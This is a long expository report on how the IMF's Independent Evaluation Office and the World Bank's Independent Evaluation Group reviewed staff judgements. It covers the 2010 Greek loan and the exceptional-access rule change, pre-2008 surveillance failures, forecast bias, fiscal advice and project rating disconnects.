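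Greece's debt stood at about 126 percent of national income at the end of 2009. As an illustration, if Greece paid 5 percent interest and balanced its budget before interest, the debt ratio would rise to about 128 percent in a year if national income grew by 3 percent in money terms, and to about 138 percent if it shrank by 4 percent. The government can run a surplus to bring the ratio down, but the tax rises and spending cuts that produce the surplus also reduce growth. Whether a debt is judged sustainable therefore depends heavily on a growth forecast and on a guess about how much austerity voters will tolerate.

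If the debt is unsustainable, the government can restructure it, which means getting its creditors to accept less money or later payment. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro-area governments firmly opposed this for Greece in 2010. They kept the IMF largely out of the discussions until late March, by which time they had ruled out starting the program with a restructuring. The bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed less than two years earlier, and many people feared that losses on Greek bonds would set off a panic over other European countries' debts.

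Senior IMF officials were split almost evenly, according to the evaluators' interviews. Some thought Greece could manage without restructuring if it took strong action. Others thought the debt was probably too high, and that a well-executed restructuring would be feasible and its effects on other countries manageable. A further group shared the doubts about the debt but thought there was no time to restructure before a large payment due in May, or that restructuring was too dangerous while Europe had no emergency fund to protect its other members. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then Managing Director, went along with the Europeans' decision. *Laid Low*, a history of the first Greek rescue, also describes senior staff with grave misgivings, so the IEO is not the only source for the split.

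The evaluators criticized the analysis behind the decision. IMF staff had identified how a Greek default might spread and had used market prices to estimate how a default in one country would change the likelihood of default in others. But the evaluators saw no rigorous analysis of how investors would behave if Greece did not restructure and its debt still looked too large. Some staff had warned about this danger, because the IMF had seen in earlier crises that investors who doubt a government's debt may rush to sell it.

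Official loans can make a later restructuring harsher for other creditors. Suppose a government owes private investors 100 and can afford to repay only 70. If the investors share the loss equally, each loses 30 percent. But if the IMF and other governments first lend it 40 to repay some investors in full, and expect to be fully repaid themselves, the remaining investors lose 30 of the 60 they are owed, or 50 percent. Something similar happened in Greece, where private creditors reduced their holdings after May 2010, leaving less privately held debt to cut in the 2012 restructuring.

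### How the IMF changed its own rule

The doubts about Greek debt created a problem with the IMF's rules. In 2002 it had adopted a policy for loans above the normal limits, which it calls exceptional access. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the policy was meant to steer the IMF away from mistakes it had made in earlier crises. It was also meant to reduce the IMF's discretion, so that it would be harder to push it into very large loans with poor prospects. A borrower had to meet four conditions:

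1. It faces unusually heavy pressure on its foreign payments and needs more than the normal limits allow.
2. There is a high probability that its public debt is sustainable in the medium term.
3. It has prospects of borrowing from private markets again before it has to repay the IMF.
4. Its program has a reasonably strong chance of success, given its plans and its political capacity to carry them out.

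The officials who doubted that Greece's debt was sustainable would not certify that it met the second condition, while those who considered it sustainable saw no need for a change. The two sides compromised on an exemption that let the IMF make a very large loan even when the debt outlook was too uncertain to meet the condition, if there was a high risk of the crisis spreading internationally. This allowed the doubters to support the loan while recording their concern. The IMF's chief lawyer advised that an exception for Greece alone would violate the principle of treating all members alike, so the exemption had to apply to any country in a similar position.

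The Board had considered such a provision when it designed the policy, but rejected it because larger countries could more easily claim that their troubles threatened everyone else. In 2010 directors had little opportunity to revisit that argument. On April 15 they received a note with a preliminary assessment that Greece met all four conditions. The evaluators found no written evidence that staff told directors anything different before issuing the paper that requested the loan. The rule change took up two sentences of that paper, in the text about whether Greece met the conditions.

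Several directors noticed the sentences, but few grasped their importance until one director raised the issue at the meeting on May 9. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that if no one had raised it, the Board would have changed the rule without fully knowing what it was doing. The Board approved the loan and the exemption in a single decision, and the IMF used the exemption again for Ireland and Portugal.

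The evaluators found that the IMF made the change on its own initiative, without a request from European governments. The Board abolished the exemption in January 2016, while the evaluation was under way. By then IMF staff had concluded that postponing action on a country's debt would not reliably stop a crisis from spreading, because it did not resolve investors' original worry.

### What the Board knew

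The Board's role in other key decisions was also mostly a formality. The policy on very large loans required management to consult directors early and informally. Management held informal meetings but did not tell directors how much Greece needed, how much Europe would contribute or how much the IMF might lend, although management, staff and the euro-area finance ministers had such figures. Directors heard the details of the Greek and Irish programs on the day the IMF announced that its staff had reached agreement with the governments. For Portugal, they had three days' notice.

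Management also did not consult the Board about whether some bondholders of Ireland's failing banks should share the losses, one of the most contentious choices in the Irish program. IMF staff wanted them to. Management discussed the proposal with the G-7 finance ministers, and European opposition blocked it. Some directors told the evaluators that they learned more from the newspapers than from informal Board meetings.

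Directors representing euro-area countries may have known more than the others, since their governments were also lending and had approved their side of each deal before the Board met. A director for a Latin American or Asian country faced an agreement that Europe had already settled and a staff paper that gave no sign of how divided the staff were.

Governments with a majority of the IMF's votes preferred not to restructure Greek debt at the start, and the evaluators did not claim that better-informed directors would have refused the loan. But an earlier discussion might have forced management to set out the alternatives, and it would have left fewer members feeling that a small group had decided without them.

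### How deep did the evaluators go?

The evaluators wanted to draw lessons for future lending and show how the IMF had reached its most important decisions. They stated near the start of their report that they did not aim to judge the merits of those decisions.

The evaluators' best evidence is therefore about procedure, the shallowest of the four depths of review. Even without some of the documents, they could establish what the Board received and when, what the rule required, and how the exemption got into the loan paper.

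The evaluators could also assess some of the staff's reasoning. They read the analysis of how the crisis might spread and saw that the staff had studied the dangers of restructuring Greece's debt far more carefully than the dangers of avoiding it. Someone checking only for signatures and deadlines would have missed this.

The evaluators' chapter on the decision to lend to Greece contains no debt projection of their own to compare with the staff's. They reported that the experts they consulted disagreed. Some thought the IMF had been right, on balance, to lend without a debt restructuring, while others thought it should have refused unless Europe agreed to one.

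The evaluators also compared the forecasts with what happened. The programs for Greece and Portugal had assumed too much growth, and Greek national income in 2012 was more than 15 percent below the first program's projection. The evaluators argued that more realistic forecasts would have shown what the budget cuts were likely to do to growth and debt. The Greek government could then have prepared for a deeper slump, or IMF staff might have persuaded the Europeans to lend more on easier terms. Still, a large error in one country during a crisis is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, and Greece also had repeated political crises and a long-running scare that it would leave the euro.

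In a 2013 review of the Greek loan, the IMF's own staff had already written that an early restructuring would have been better for Greece, although its euro-area partners would not accept it. The independent evaluators, surprisingly, avoided that judgement, but the staff had judged only what would have been better for Greece. Whether the IMF should have insisted on restructuring depends on what would have happened to Italy, Spain and their banks if Greece had stopped paying in full in May 2010, which the evaluators could not observe.

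A review by the Peterson Institute (2016), a Washington think tank, called the report's language bureaucratically constrained but its underlying message distinctly critical of the IMF. According to the review, the report found that the IMF was subject to excessive political influence, had no coherent strategy for the euro area and failed to meet its own standard of transparency. The review also considered the report balanced on the decision not to restructure Greek debt.

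### Lagarde's reply and the Board's verdict

The evaluators recommended that the Board and management develop procedures to minimize the room for political intervention in the IMF's technical analysis. They based this recommendation partly on how the troika worked. The European Commission negotiated on behalf of the euro-area governments, whose parliaments had to approve the money. IMF staff had to agree on a common position with the Commission before they talked to the borrower, so they were exposed to the politics of the creditor countries much earlier than in an ordinary program. The evaluators concluded from interviews and some internal documents that staff had occasionally felt pressured to accept a less-than-ideal outcome.

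Lagarde, who became Managing Director a year after the Greek decision, answered all five of the report's recommendations in a statement published with it. She considered the euro-area programs "a qualified success". They had given Europe time to build its emergency funds, and Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus had returned to growth and to market borrowing. She conceded that the growth assumptions for Greece had proved much too optimistic, but attributed the depth of its slump largely to political crises, vested interests and poor implementation.

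She agreed that the IMF's technical analysis should remain independent. But she did not accept the recommendation's premise, which she said the IEO had failed to establish, and she saw no need for new procedures. The table attached to her statement nonetheless lists her position as "Qualified Support".

She had a case, because the evaluators wrote only that the arrangement "potentially" exposed technical judgements to pressure. They also found that IMF staff often held their ground with the Europeans, and that each member of the troika could in practice veto a program. The staff's doubts about Greek debt even appeared in the loan paper, as the exemption. The report shows that governments overrode the advice of some economists, but it offers much weaker evidence that anyone made those economists change their analysis.

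But the evaluators could hardly have settled that question with the evidence they had. Papers were missing, some discussions had left no record, and the zone of privacy covers the Managing Director's confidential exchanges with European leaders, where political pressure would most likely appear. An institution that cannot produce a full record of its decisions should be slow to fault its evaluators for not proving what happened. The right response would have been to leave the question open, and the recommended procedures might have been worth having anyway.

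The Board discussed the report on July 19, 2016 and broadly endorsed the recommendations, with some caveats. On political intervention, directors agreed that technical analysis should be independent, but only some saw merit in new procedures to protect that independence. Many thought political considerations could help make a program feasible. Directors acknowledged that the Board should have considered the exemption more carefully and transparently, but most believed the existing checks were adequate. Moises Schwartz, then the IEO's director, wrote in his foreword that all five recommendations had received full or qualified support. The support for the recommendation on political intervention did not commit anyone to do what the evaluators had proposed.

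Directors gave the evaluators more support on access. They noted "with concern" how hard it had been for the evaluators to obtain confidential documents in time, and welcomed Lagarde's proposal for a protocol between the IEO and the staff.

### New rules for old problems

In March 2017 the Board approved management's plan for following up the report. The next month the IMF (2017) reported that staff were working with the IEO on a protocol for sharing information. Notes of a meeting that April, in the Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluation at the IMF* (2017), also mention the protocol and mildly describe the trouble over the European evaluation as "some challenges".

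The result was a memorandum from the Managing Director to all staff, the IMF's *Staff Cooperation with the Independent Evaluation Office*. It replaced a memo of April 2002, which according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Cooperation with IMF Staff* had by then been in use for about 15 years. The new memo contains the duties and the three exceptions that the 2025 policy repeats. It also spells out how staff should behave:

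- They do not need a supervisor's permission to answer the IEO, or to tell the supervisor about a request.
- They cannot decline an interview because the events were long ago or they think they have little to say.
- They should not hide information because it reflects badly on the IMF.
- The memo encourages them to volunteer relevant papers that the evaluators have not asked for.
- If someone hands over a secret paper in an interview, the evaluators must tell the department that coordinates with the IEO that they have it, so that it stays secure. They do not reveal who gave it to them.

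The memo also allowed staff to raise a concern if they thought handing over a strictly confidential paper would interfere with the IMF's operations. The coordinating department would then look for a solution with the IEO. The 2025 policy does not list such interference among the grounds for withholding a document. It deals with interference mainly by having the IEO consult staff on the end date of each evaluation period.

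Evaluators can fail to get a document because they have no right to see it, because nobody wrote or kept it, or because nobody settles a dispute about it in time. The evaluation of the euro-area loans suffered from at least the second and third problems, and the rules on what evaluators had a right to see were unclear. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the IMF has gone further with some than with others.

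The right to documents is much clearer now. Staff know that they must comply and that emails and informal notes count as documents. But the zone of privacy remains, so evaluators studying a similar rescue would still have no right to the Managing Director's confidential correspondence with the governments that wanted the rescue.

The memo and the policy do little about missing records. An economist who kept a paper in a personal file now has a clear duty to produce it on request, but the evaluators must first learn that it exists. The access rules specify which papers staff must hand over, but not which ones they must write. If somebody made a decision over the telephone and never wrote it down, the evaluators can learn of it only if a participant describes it in an interview. In 2016 the evaluators had asked the Board for guidelines on recording how staff and management make important decisions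 about programs, and on keeping records of the Board's informal meetings.

Disputes now have a clear route, through the chair of the Evaluation Committee to the Board. The memo calls for prompt consultation with the chair, but neither it nor the 2025 policy sets a deadline for a ruling. The department keeps the document during a dispute, so a delay does it no harm but may leave the evaluators unable to write a chapter. The IMF could reduce the incentive to stall by requiring staff to hand over a disputed paper after, say, 30 days unless the Board had ruled otherwise.

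Even with a deadline, the Board would still rule on the IEO's final appeal under the current rules. The Board had approved the loan to Greece, and some of its members had tried to stop the IEO from evaluating it.

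## How far did the IMF's evaluators get into the economists' judgements?

Evaluators who have obtained the IMF's papers still have to judge whether the economics in them was sound. They can't observe what would have happened if the IMF had given better advice, so the IEO's teams combine several imperfect kinds of evidence. In evaluations published between 2011 and 2025, they assessed the IMF's warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, its forecasts, its largest loans and its advice on government budgets in this way.

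### How an IEO team tests expert work

Much of the evidence is in IMF staff papers. For the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025), evaluators did a desk review of 35 countries and two currency unions in six periods. They also interviewed staff, executive directors, national officials and outside experts, and surveyed member governments and the IMF economists who lead missions to them.

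Surveys give less detail than interviews but reach more people. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Forecasts* (2014) surveyed the IMF economists responsible for each country's forecast, and the central bank and finance ministry of each of 187 members. Officials from more than two-thirds of the membership replied.

Where staff have made the same kind of judgement many times, evaluators can use statistics. The forecasting team compared two decades of growth forecasts with what happened. The fiscal team used a large language model to classify whether staff had advised tightening the budget in each report from the IMF's regular reviews of individual economies (Article IV consultations) from 1998 to 2023. A small office could hardly read all those reports closely. Its classifications show what staff advised, but not whether the advice was good.

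The IEO also brings in outside economists. Seven worked on the fiscal evaluation, including Barry Eichengreen and José Antonio Ocampo, and some wrote background papers with team members.

When no single source settles a question, evaluators look for agreement among several, which they call triangulation. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) approached each question from independent angles and treated matching answers as confirmation. If one source contradicted the rest, the evaluators looked into it further and discarded that source's claim unless other evidence supported it.

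Suppose a forecaster tells the evaluators that her manager disliked gloomy forecasts. She may be saying so because she has a grudge against the manager. But if forecasters in other departments say the same, and old drafts show that gloomy numbers were removed after review, her grudge would explain little of the evidence.

But agreement is weaker evidence when the sources have influenced each other. Everyone the evaluators interviewed about the crisis knew how it had ended, and many had probably read the same accounts of its causes. Discarding unsupported outliers is also risky in a study of groupthink, because the few people who had been right before the crisis were outliers.

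The sources sometimes disagree. In the forecasting survey, three-quarters of officials said the IMF's growth forecasts for their own country were about right, 18 percent said they were consistently too low, and only 6 percent said they were consistently too high. But the statistics showed that the forecasts had been too high on average across all members. The survey is good evidence that officials trusted the forecasts, but the forecast errors are better evidence of how good the forecasts were.

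### Why did the IMF give so little warning of the 2008 crisis?

The 2011 evaluation covered the IMF's surveillance from 2004 to the start of the crisis in mid-2007. The evaluators wanted to know whether the IMF had noticed the risks building up and told its members about them. They did not fault it for failing to predict the crisis or its timing, which they considered inherently unpredictable. They examined the IMF's global reports, its advice to the countries where the crisis began, such as the United States and Britain, and its advice to a selection of other countries.

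The IMF had mentioned many of the risks in its *Global Financial Stability Report*, but only in general terms, without estimating how large they were. Its better-known *World Economic Outlook* remained optimistic, and as late as April 2007 it predicted continued strong growth and said that global risks had declined since the previous September.

Some of the advice now looks very bad. IMF staff praised light regulation in the United States and recommended the American and British approaches to other countries. They thought German banks were not profitable enough and noted that cautious Canadian banks earned less than American ones. Iceland's banks grew from about 100 percent of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent, but in 2007 the staff worried more about the economy overheating than about the banks, and called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable".

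The evaluators compared these statements with what followed, and also checked some of them against evidence the IMF already had. For example, staff repeatedly urged the United States to cut its budget deficit to reduce its current account deficit, which is roughly the amount by which a country spends more than it earns. But in 2006, economists in another IMF department found that the current account closely followed household saving and had little to do with the government's budget. The staff still paid little attention to policies that might have curbed household borrowing. This check belongs to the second depth of review, where an evaluator asks whether the conclusion follows from the staff's own data.

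The evaluators also had something close to the third depth, a separate analysis. Since 2001, the IMF had screened emerging economies for signs of crisis. The screening worked fairly well. On data from September 2007, it rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF loan as having medium or high vulnerability. Some senior staff and directors had suggested including rich countries as early as 2003 or 2004, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Its staff then tried the new version on data that had been available in 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as having a high risk of crisis. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office acknowledged that this result is weak because the staff designed the new test after they knew what had gone wrong.

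### Groupthink and self-censorship

The evaluators blamed the failure on several things, including departments that did not share information and weak oversight by management. But they particularly emphasized groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to reason from shared assumptions without challenging them. They described the IMF's staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists who believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble and that rich countries were unlikely to have financial crises. The evaluators thought the staff were also too impressed by the expertise of American and British officials, who believed much the same.

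Self-censorship differs from groupthink in that the economist sees the danger but keeps quiet about it. The evidence for it came mainly from interviews. Several senior staff members said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Many believed there were limits to how far they could criticize the IMF's largest shareholders, and that management would side with the governments in a dispute. A few governments had asked the IMF to replace a member of the team working on their country, and staff across the institution knew about these requests.

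Staff and management reported no overt pressure from the United States to change the IMF's messages, although officials in some other large, rich countries had explicitly pressed staff to tone down criticism. The evaluators concluded that politics had not been a major cause of the failure, with the possible exception of self-censorship.

The evaluators also drew on a survey done for a separate IEO evaluation of the IMF's research. Most staff who responded said that their research and its conclusions had to be consistent with the IMF's views. According to *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, that evaluation also found that academics and national officials thought IMF research reached predetermined conclusions.

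The evidence for groupthink is more mixed. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in a speech that financial innovation could make a crisis worse and that banks might stop lending to each other. The IMF put the speech on its website, but it affected neither the work program nor the main publications. Most people who tried to explain this to the evaluators said colleagues had considered such a crisis improbable, which fits groupthink. Others said some colleagues had resented Rajan taking the lead on financial issues, which sounds more like internal rivalry.

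Most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 *Global Financial Stability Report* did not accept its conclusion that financial innovation had made banks more resilient, and neither did management or many directors. The failure therefore seems to have been less a shared false belief than an inability to turn doubts into a published warning. The evaluators found a plausible reason for this. Other departments usually commented on a paper after its authors had made up their minds, and the authors changed little in response.

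IMF staff broadly agreed with all five of the evaluators' recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. In their written response (IMF 2011), they called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They thought colleagues had probably considered the contrarian views and wrongly judged them weaker than the mainstream evidence. They also pointed out that most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis, while the people the evaluators cited as prescient were mainly "macroeconomists with PhDs from U.S.-U.K. universities".

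Staff also thought the evaluators had been too quick to dismiss the lack of data about banks' hidden risks. The evaluators were at least partly right. In April 2008, IMF staff estimated that financial institutions could lose as much as a trillion dollars, without having access to any more data than before. They had also praised the same financial systems despite lacking the data.

Staff had a stronger case about false alarms. The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasizing risks. Suppose that a crisis begins in 4 of every 100 country-years, and that an IMF that warned more readily would catch three of the four but also raise an alarm in a tenth of the other years. It would issue about 13 warnings, of which about 10 would be false. That could still be worthwhile, because a missed crisis can do far more harm than a false alarm, but governments might stop listening.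 Because the evaluators studied the years before a disaster, they learned a great deal about missed warnings and much less about false ones. They did record one prominent false alarm, the IMF's years of warnings about a sudden collapse of the dollar, which instead became a safe haven in the crisis.

### Were the forecasts too optimistic?

The team that evaluated the IMF's forecasts had many comparable judgements to study, because the IMF publishes forecasts for nearly all its members twice a year. The team examined the forecasts for 1990 to 2011, the process that produced them, and whether staff learned from their errors.

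They defined the error as the actual growth rate minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too optimistic. Forecasts are biased if their errors lean in one direction, and accurate if the errors are small. A forecaster who is 3 points too high one year and 3 points too low the next is unbiased but inaccurate, while one who is always half a point too high is biased but fairly accurate.

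The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* gives the median errors in percentage points. The last column below applies the errors for recessions to an economy that shrinks by 3 percent.

| When the IMF made the forecast | Median error, all years | Median error, recessions | Forecast for an economy that then shrank by 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring of the year before | -0.29 | -6.27 | 3.3 percent |
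| Autumn of the year before | -0.20 | -5.73 | 2.7 percent |
| Spring of the same year | 0.00 | -3.69 | 0.7 percent |
| Autumn of the same year | 0.00 | -1.52 | -1.5 percent |

The first forecast is the outcome minus the error, which is -3 minus -6.27, or 3.27. In the spring of the year before the recession, then, staff would have expected healthy growth. By the following spring they would have expected stagnation, and even that autumn, with the year nearly over, they would have forecast only half the decline. The global recession of 2009 fits this pattern. In the autumn of 2008, the IMF's forecasts of the next year's growth in rich countries were typically about 3.6 percentage points too high.

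Outside recessions, the median error in year-ahead forecasts was zero. The evaluators thought it difficult to argue that the IMF was consistently optimistic, because the bias depended heavily on recessions and varied over time and between regions. They also noted that private forecasters were equally bad at predicting recessions.

That conclusion is a little too comforting. Nobody knows in advance which years to leave out, and leaving out recessions removes the worst years. Rare disasters also have little effect on a median. If one year in ten has a recession and an error of -6.27, and the other nine forecasts are perfect, the median error is zero but the average is about -0.6. The average matters more to a lender, because borrowers get into trouble in the bad years.

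The evaluators also tested whether staff had used the information available to them. If the IMF's own forecast for the United States helps to predict the error in its forecast for Mexico, for example, the economist responsible for Mexico did not take full account of the American forecast. An earlier review commissioned by the IMF had found this sort of pattern with the forecasts for the United States and Germany. The IEO found that the pattern persisted and also held for the forecasts for China. This test let the evaluators identify a flaw in the staff's reasoning without producing a better forecast themselves.

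The evaluators also compared the IMF's forecasts with private ones collected by the firm Consensus Economics. The short-term forecasts were about equally accurate and had very similar errors for the largest economies, which the evaluators took as evidence against a bias specific to the IMF. But the two sets of forecasts are not independent, because IMF reviewers check staff forecasts against those of other forecasters and ask for a justification if they differ. An economist can therefore avoid questions by staying close to the consensus. The evaluators also suspected that staff thought wrongly predicting a recession was worse than failing to predict one.

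### Optimism in the largest loans

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined 103 lending programs from 2002 to 2011 to test the common belief that the IMF makes optimistic forecasts to justify its loans. For short-term growth, it found statistically significant optimism only in programs with exceptional access, which are very large loans of the kind Greece received. In other programs, the forecasts were either too pessimistic or not significantly biased.

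The evaluators' interviews suggest why staff might have been more optimistic about growth for the largest loans. An optimistic forecast can encourage other creditors to lend. Programs also set targets for the budget deficit but not for growth, so a borrower that misses its budget target can blame disappointing growth. Staff tended to be too pessimistic about the budget in these programs, which made the target easier to meet.

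This looks like the result of negotiation, but the optimism about growth could also be an honest mistake, because countries that need enormous loans are usually in deep crises and forecasters everywhere miss deep recessions. The optimism usually shrank or reversed at the program's first review, about three months later. By then staff had new data and the loan was already in place, so the improvement fits either explanation.

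Optimism was more widespread in forecasts for several years ahead. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of 180 countries had growth forecasts that were too high on average, although the bias was statistically significant in only 20 to 30 percent of them. Countries with a history of IMF programs received more optimistic forecasts than others, but the evidence for this was strong only in forecasts three years ahead.

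In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2014), Christine Lagarde was satisfied that program forecasts had been unbiased "in the majority of cases". That is correct if each program counts equally. But forecasts for the very large programs tended to be optimistic, and those programs accounted for more than 80 percent of the money the IMF disbursed. The IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2014) records that executive directors were less satisfied. They wanted staff to learn more from forecast errors, and thought better incentives could improve the forecasts' accuracy and independence.

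In its 2024 evaluation of the exceptional access policy, the IEO returned to the largest loans. Most of the 38 programs it studied fell short even though borrowers had largely kept their promises, so the evaluators had good reason to suspect the programs' design.

The evaluators could not entirely rule out bad luck, or show how many of these countries would have recovered under a different program. The sample probably includes many of the large loans from the forecasting study, so the two evaluations are not fully independent evidence of optimism. Still, the IEO had moved from measuring forecast errors to asking what happened to the programs built on those forecasts, which matters more to the Board that approves the loans.

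### Advice on taxes and spending

Bad advice to a government is much harder to identify than a bad forecast, which eventually becomes obvious. The fiscal evaluation covered the IMF's advice on taxes, spending and borrowing from 2008 to 2023. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had responded to changing circumstances, whether its advice to individual countries matched its global message, and whether it treated similar countries alike.

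The evaluators credited the IMF with calling early for governments to borrow and spend more during the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. But they found that the staff who advised individual countries gave more cautious advice than the global reports did, mainly because the staff worried about debt and whether countries could keep borrowing from markets. The staff mostly continued to recommend tighter budgets outside the rich countries. Their advice also responded more strongly to a weak economy in rich countries than in poorer ones.

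Poorer governments often find it harder to borrow in a slump, so the difference may have been justified. To check this, evaluators would want the staff's calculations of how the recommended budget would affect growth and debt. Such calculations were fairly common for rich countries but rare elsewhere, partly because the data were poor. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that staff did not always appear to base their advice on their own tools for assessing debt. These are useful findings about the staff's reasoning, but they do not establish whether the advice was right. The evaluators judged the advice against the IMF's own surveillance framework, so they were mainly checking whether staff had done what the IMF expected of good advisers.

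The IEO was more direct about budgets in another 2014 evaluation, of the IMF's response to the financial crisis, which concluded that the IMF had recommended austerity too early. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO report criticises IMF policy recommendations* (2014), Lagarde strongly rejected this finding. She said that countries with rapidly rising debts had been right to begin measured cuts, and accused the evaluators of neglecting the context. Isabel Ortiz of the International Labour Organization complained that the evaluators had not gone far enough, because the IMF had given the same advice to many developing countries.

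In this case, the most telling technical correction came from the IMF's own economists. In 2013, Olivier Blanchard, then its chief economist, and Daniel Leigh showed that forecasters had systematically underestimated how much budget cuts would reduce growth between 2009 and 2012. Economists call this effect the fiscal multiplier, and underestimating it can make austerity look far less painful than it will be. Blanchard and Leigh were testing a specific number, and they had the standing to make their colleagues pay attention. Their work suggests that people outside an evaluation office can also show an institution that its experts are wrong, although few institutions can count on a chief economist who wants to publish such a result.

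The 2025 evaluators recommended clearer advice, fuller use of the staff's analytical tools, more specific guidance on debt, and a better account of the trade-off between long-term spending and sustainable debt. Pablo Moreno, the IEO's director, wrote in his foreword that the Managing Director and executive directors had supported the recommendations. These would have been difficult to object to because, unlike the 2014 criticism of austerity, they did not require anyone to admit that a major piece of advice had been wrong.

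### Process or substance?

In 2006, an outside panel reviewing the IEO criticized it for focusing more on process than on substance. If evaluators mostly describe meetings and missing memos, the Board learns little about whether the economics was right.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) collected more than 300 findings from the IEO's first 20 evaluations, but deliberately excluded findings specific to one topic, such as the technical quality of the IMF's research. The most frequent findings concerned the Board's guidance and oversight, isolated departments, attention to risk, knowledge of local circumstances, and equal treatment of members. Because of the exclusion, this list cannot be used to judge how much of the IEO's work dealt with substance, even though it seems at first to support the criticism.

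The later evaluations are better evidence, and they partly answer the criticism. The evaluators judged the IMF's pre-crisis message to be wrong, measured the errors in its forecasts, and called its turn to austerity premature. But their recommendations were often about process. After the crisis they recommended more candour and less isolated departments, and after studying forecasts they recommended more learning, guidance and transparency. That may be sensible, because an evaluator can recommend a better review process with more confidence than a better growth forecast for Hungary.

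The evaluators have judged the substance of the staff's views most boldly when they could compare many similar cases or when events had already discredited those views. They have been more cautious about single decisions where nobody had tried the alternative. In the Greek evaluation, they expressly declined to judge the merits of the main decisions.

Newer evaluations could test this pattern. The IEO published its evaluation of the IMF's climate work in May 2026, but the IMF adopted its climate strategy only in 2021, so there can have been few long-run outcomes to check the staff's analysis against. An evaluation of the IMF's work on debt in low-income countries would be a better test, because staff regularly have to judge whether those debts are sustainable. The IEO described that evaluation as forthcoming in December 2025 and does not appear to have published it by early October 2026.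 It could follow up the fiscal evaluators' finding that the staff's standard method for these countries did not systematically account for when debts fall due or which currencies they are in.

### Do the evaluators share the economists' blind spots?

The IEO's evaluators are mostly economists too, and they may find the same assumptions natural. Their work before the crisis offers a rough test of this. In 2006 the IEO evaluated both the IMF's global surveillance and its program for assessing members' financial systems. It recommended better stress tests for banks, more attention to links across borders, and closer ties between the study of finance and of the wider economy. This was good advice, but none of the earlier IEO recommendations that the 2011 team listed as still relevant directly challenged the belief that large banks in rich countries were safe. The evaluators had noticed that the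 IMF was not joining up its work, but apparently had not noticed what it was missing as a result.

The evaluators missed the crisis, but so did nearly everyone else, and forecasting one was not their job. Still, their failure to see it suggests that evaluators can spot organizational weaknesses more easily than a false belief they share with the people they evaluate.

Outside experts can help if they already disagree with the staff. The team showed a preliminary version of the 2011 report to an advisory group of ten, including William White, an economist who had argued years earlier that central banks should pay more attention to credit and asset prices. National officials often named him among the few who had warned of trouble. The staff's remark about American and British doctorates strengthens the case for choosing someone like White, because if the people who saw the danger had the same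 training as those who missed it, an evaluation office should look for economists with a record of independent judgement and worry less about where they studied.

A record of this kind can also mislead, because someone who predicts a crisis every year will eventually be right. The timing of the advice matters too. White's group met to discuss the report in October 2010, when most of the research was done, so it could more easily challenge the conclusions than change the research questions.

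The supply of suitable outsiders is also limited. Ocampo, one of the consultants on the 2025 fiscal evaluation, had led the outside panel that reviewed the IEO itself in 2013. His knowledge of the office was useful, but someone who moves between judging an evaluation office and working for it is less of an outsider. The IEO also chooses its consultants and has the final say on their findings, so they can correct its blind spots only if its director is willing to hire people who will disagree with the office and to publish what they find.

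## What does the World Bank gain by having evaluators check staff's ratings of their own projects?

The World Bank's IEG checks the grade that staff give each completed lending project, whereas the IMF's evaluators choose which judgements to examine. IEG's evaluators review about 300 projects a year, almost always without visiting them.

### From the staff's report to the final rating

Suppose the Bank lends a government money to repair rural roads so that farmers can get to market faster. When the project closes, the team leader who supervised its final stage writes a completion report or delegates it. The report compares the project's results with its objectives and proposes a rating for the outcome. The Bank has required a completion report for every project since 1973.

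An IEG reviewer then reads the report, interviews the last team leader and rates the project on the same criteria the staff used. The reviewer can confirm or change the staff's rating. The reviewer also grades the report, including the quality of its evidence and whether its lessons follow from its analysis. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025), the office completed 307 of these desk reviews in the financial year 2025.

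Until recently, the IEG also chose some projects for a deeper assessment. Evaluators went through the Bank's files and usually visited the country, then rated the project again. The rating from this assessment replaces the one from the desk review (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, *World Bank Project Ratings*).

The outcome rating has six grades, based on how serious the project's shortcomings were. The last column of the table comes from Kilby and Michaelowa's *What influences World Bank project evaluations?* (2016) and covers completion reports from 1995 to 2012. Nearly all of these ratings had already passed the IEG's desk review.

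| Outcome rating | Shortcomings | Percent of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Highly satisfactory | None | 5 |
| Satisfactory | Minor | 44 |
| Moderately satisfactory | Moderate | 25 |
| Moderately unsatisfactory | Significant | 9 |
| Unsatisfactory | Major | 15 |
| Highly unsatisfactory | Severe | 2 |

The Bank usually counts the top three grades as success, which gives a success rate of 74 percent here. But the ratings measure each project against its own objectives, so a team that promised little can earn a better grade than one that promised a lot and achieved most of it. In 2010 the Bank abolished the group that had checked the quality of objectives when projects began.

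The ratings also can't be compared across the World Bank Group. Evaluators judge the International Finance Corporation's investments partly against market or industry benchmarks, according to the concept note for the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025* (2025). A director therefore can't use the ratings to decide whether the Group should lend for roads or invest in a private factory.

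### How far apart are the staff and the evaluators?

The Bank calls a significant difference between the two ratings a "disconnect". A simple measure of it across many projects is the share that staff rated as successful minus the share that the IEG rated as successful.

*Behind the Mirror* (2016), a report by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), examines this system. In the financial years 2012 to 2014, IEG reviewers lowered the ratings of 34 percent of Bank projects. Some of those projects will have moved from success to failure, and others only from, say, satisfactory to moderately satisfactory.

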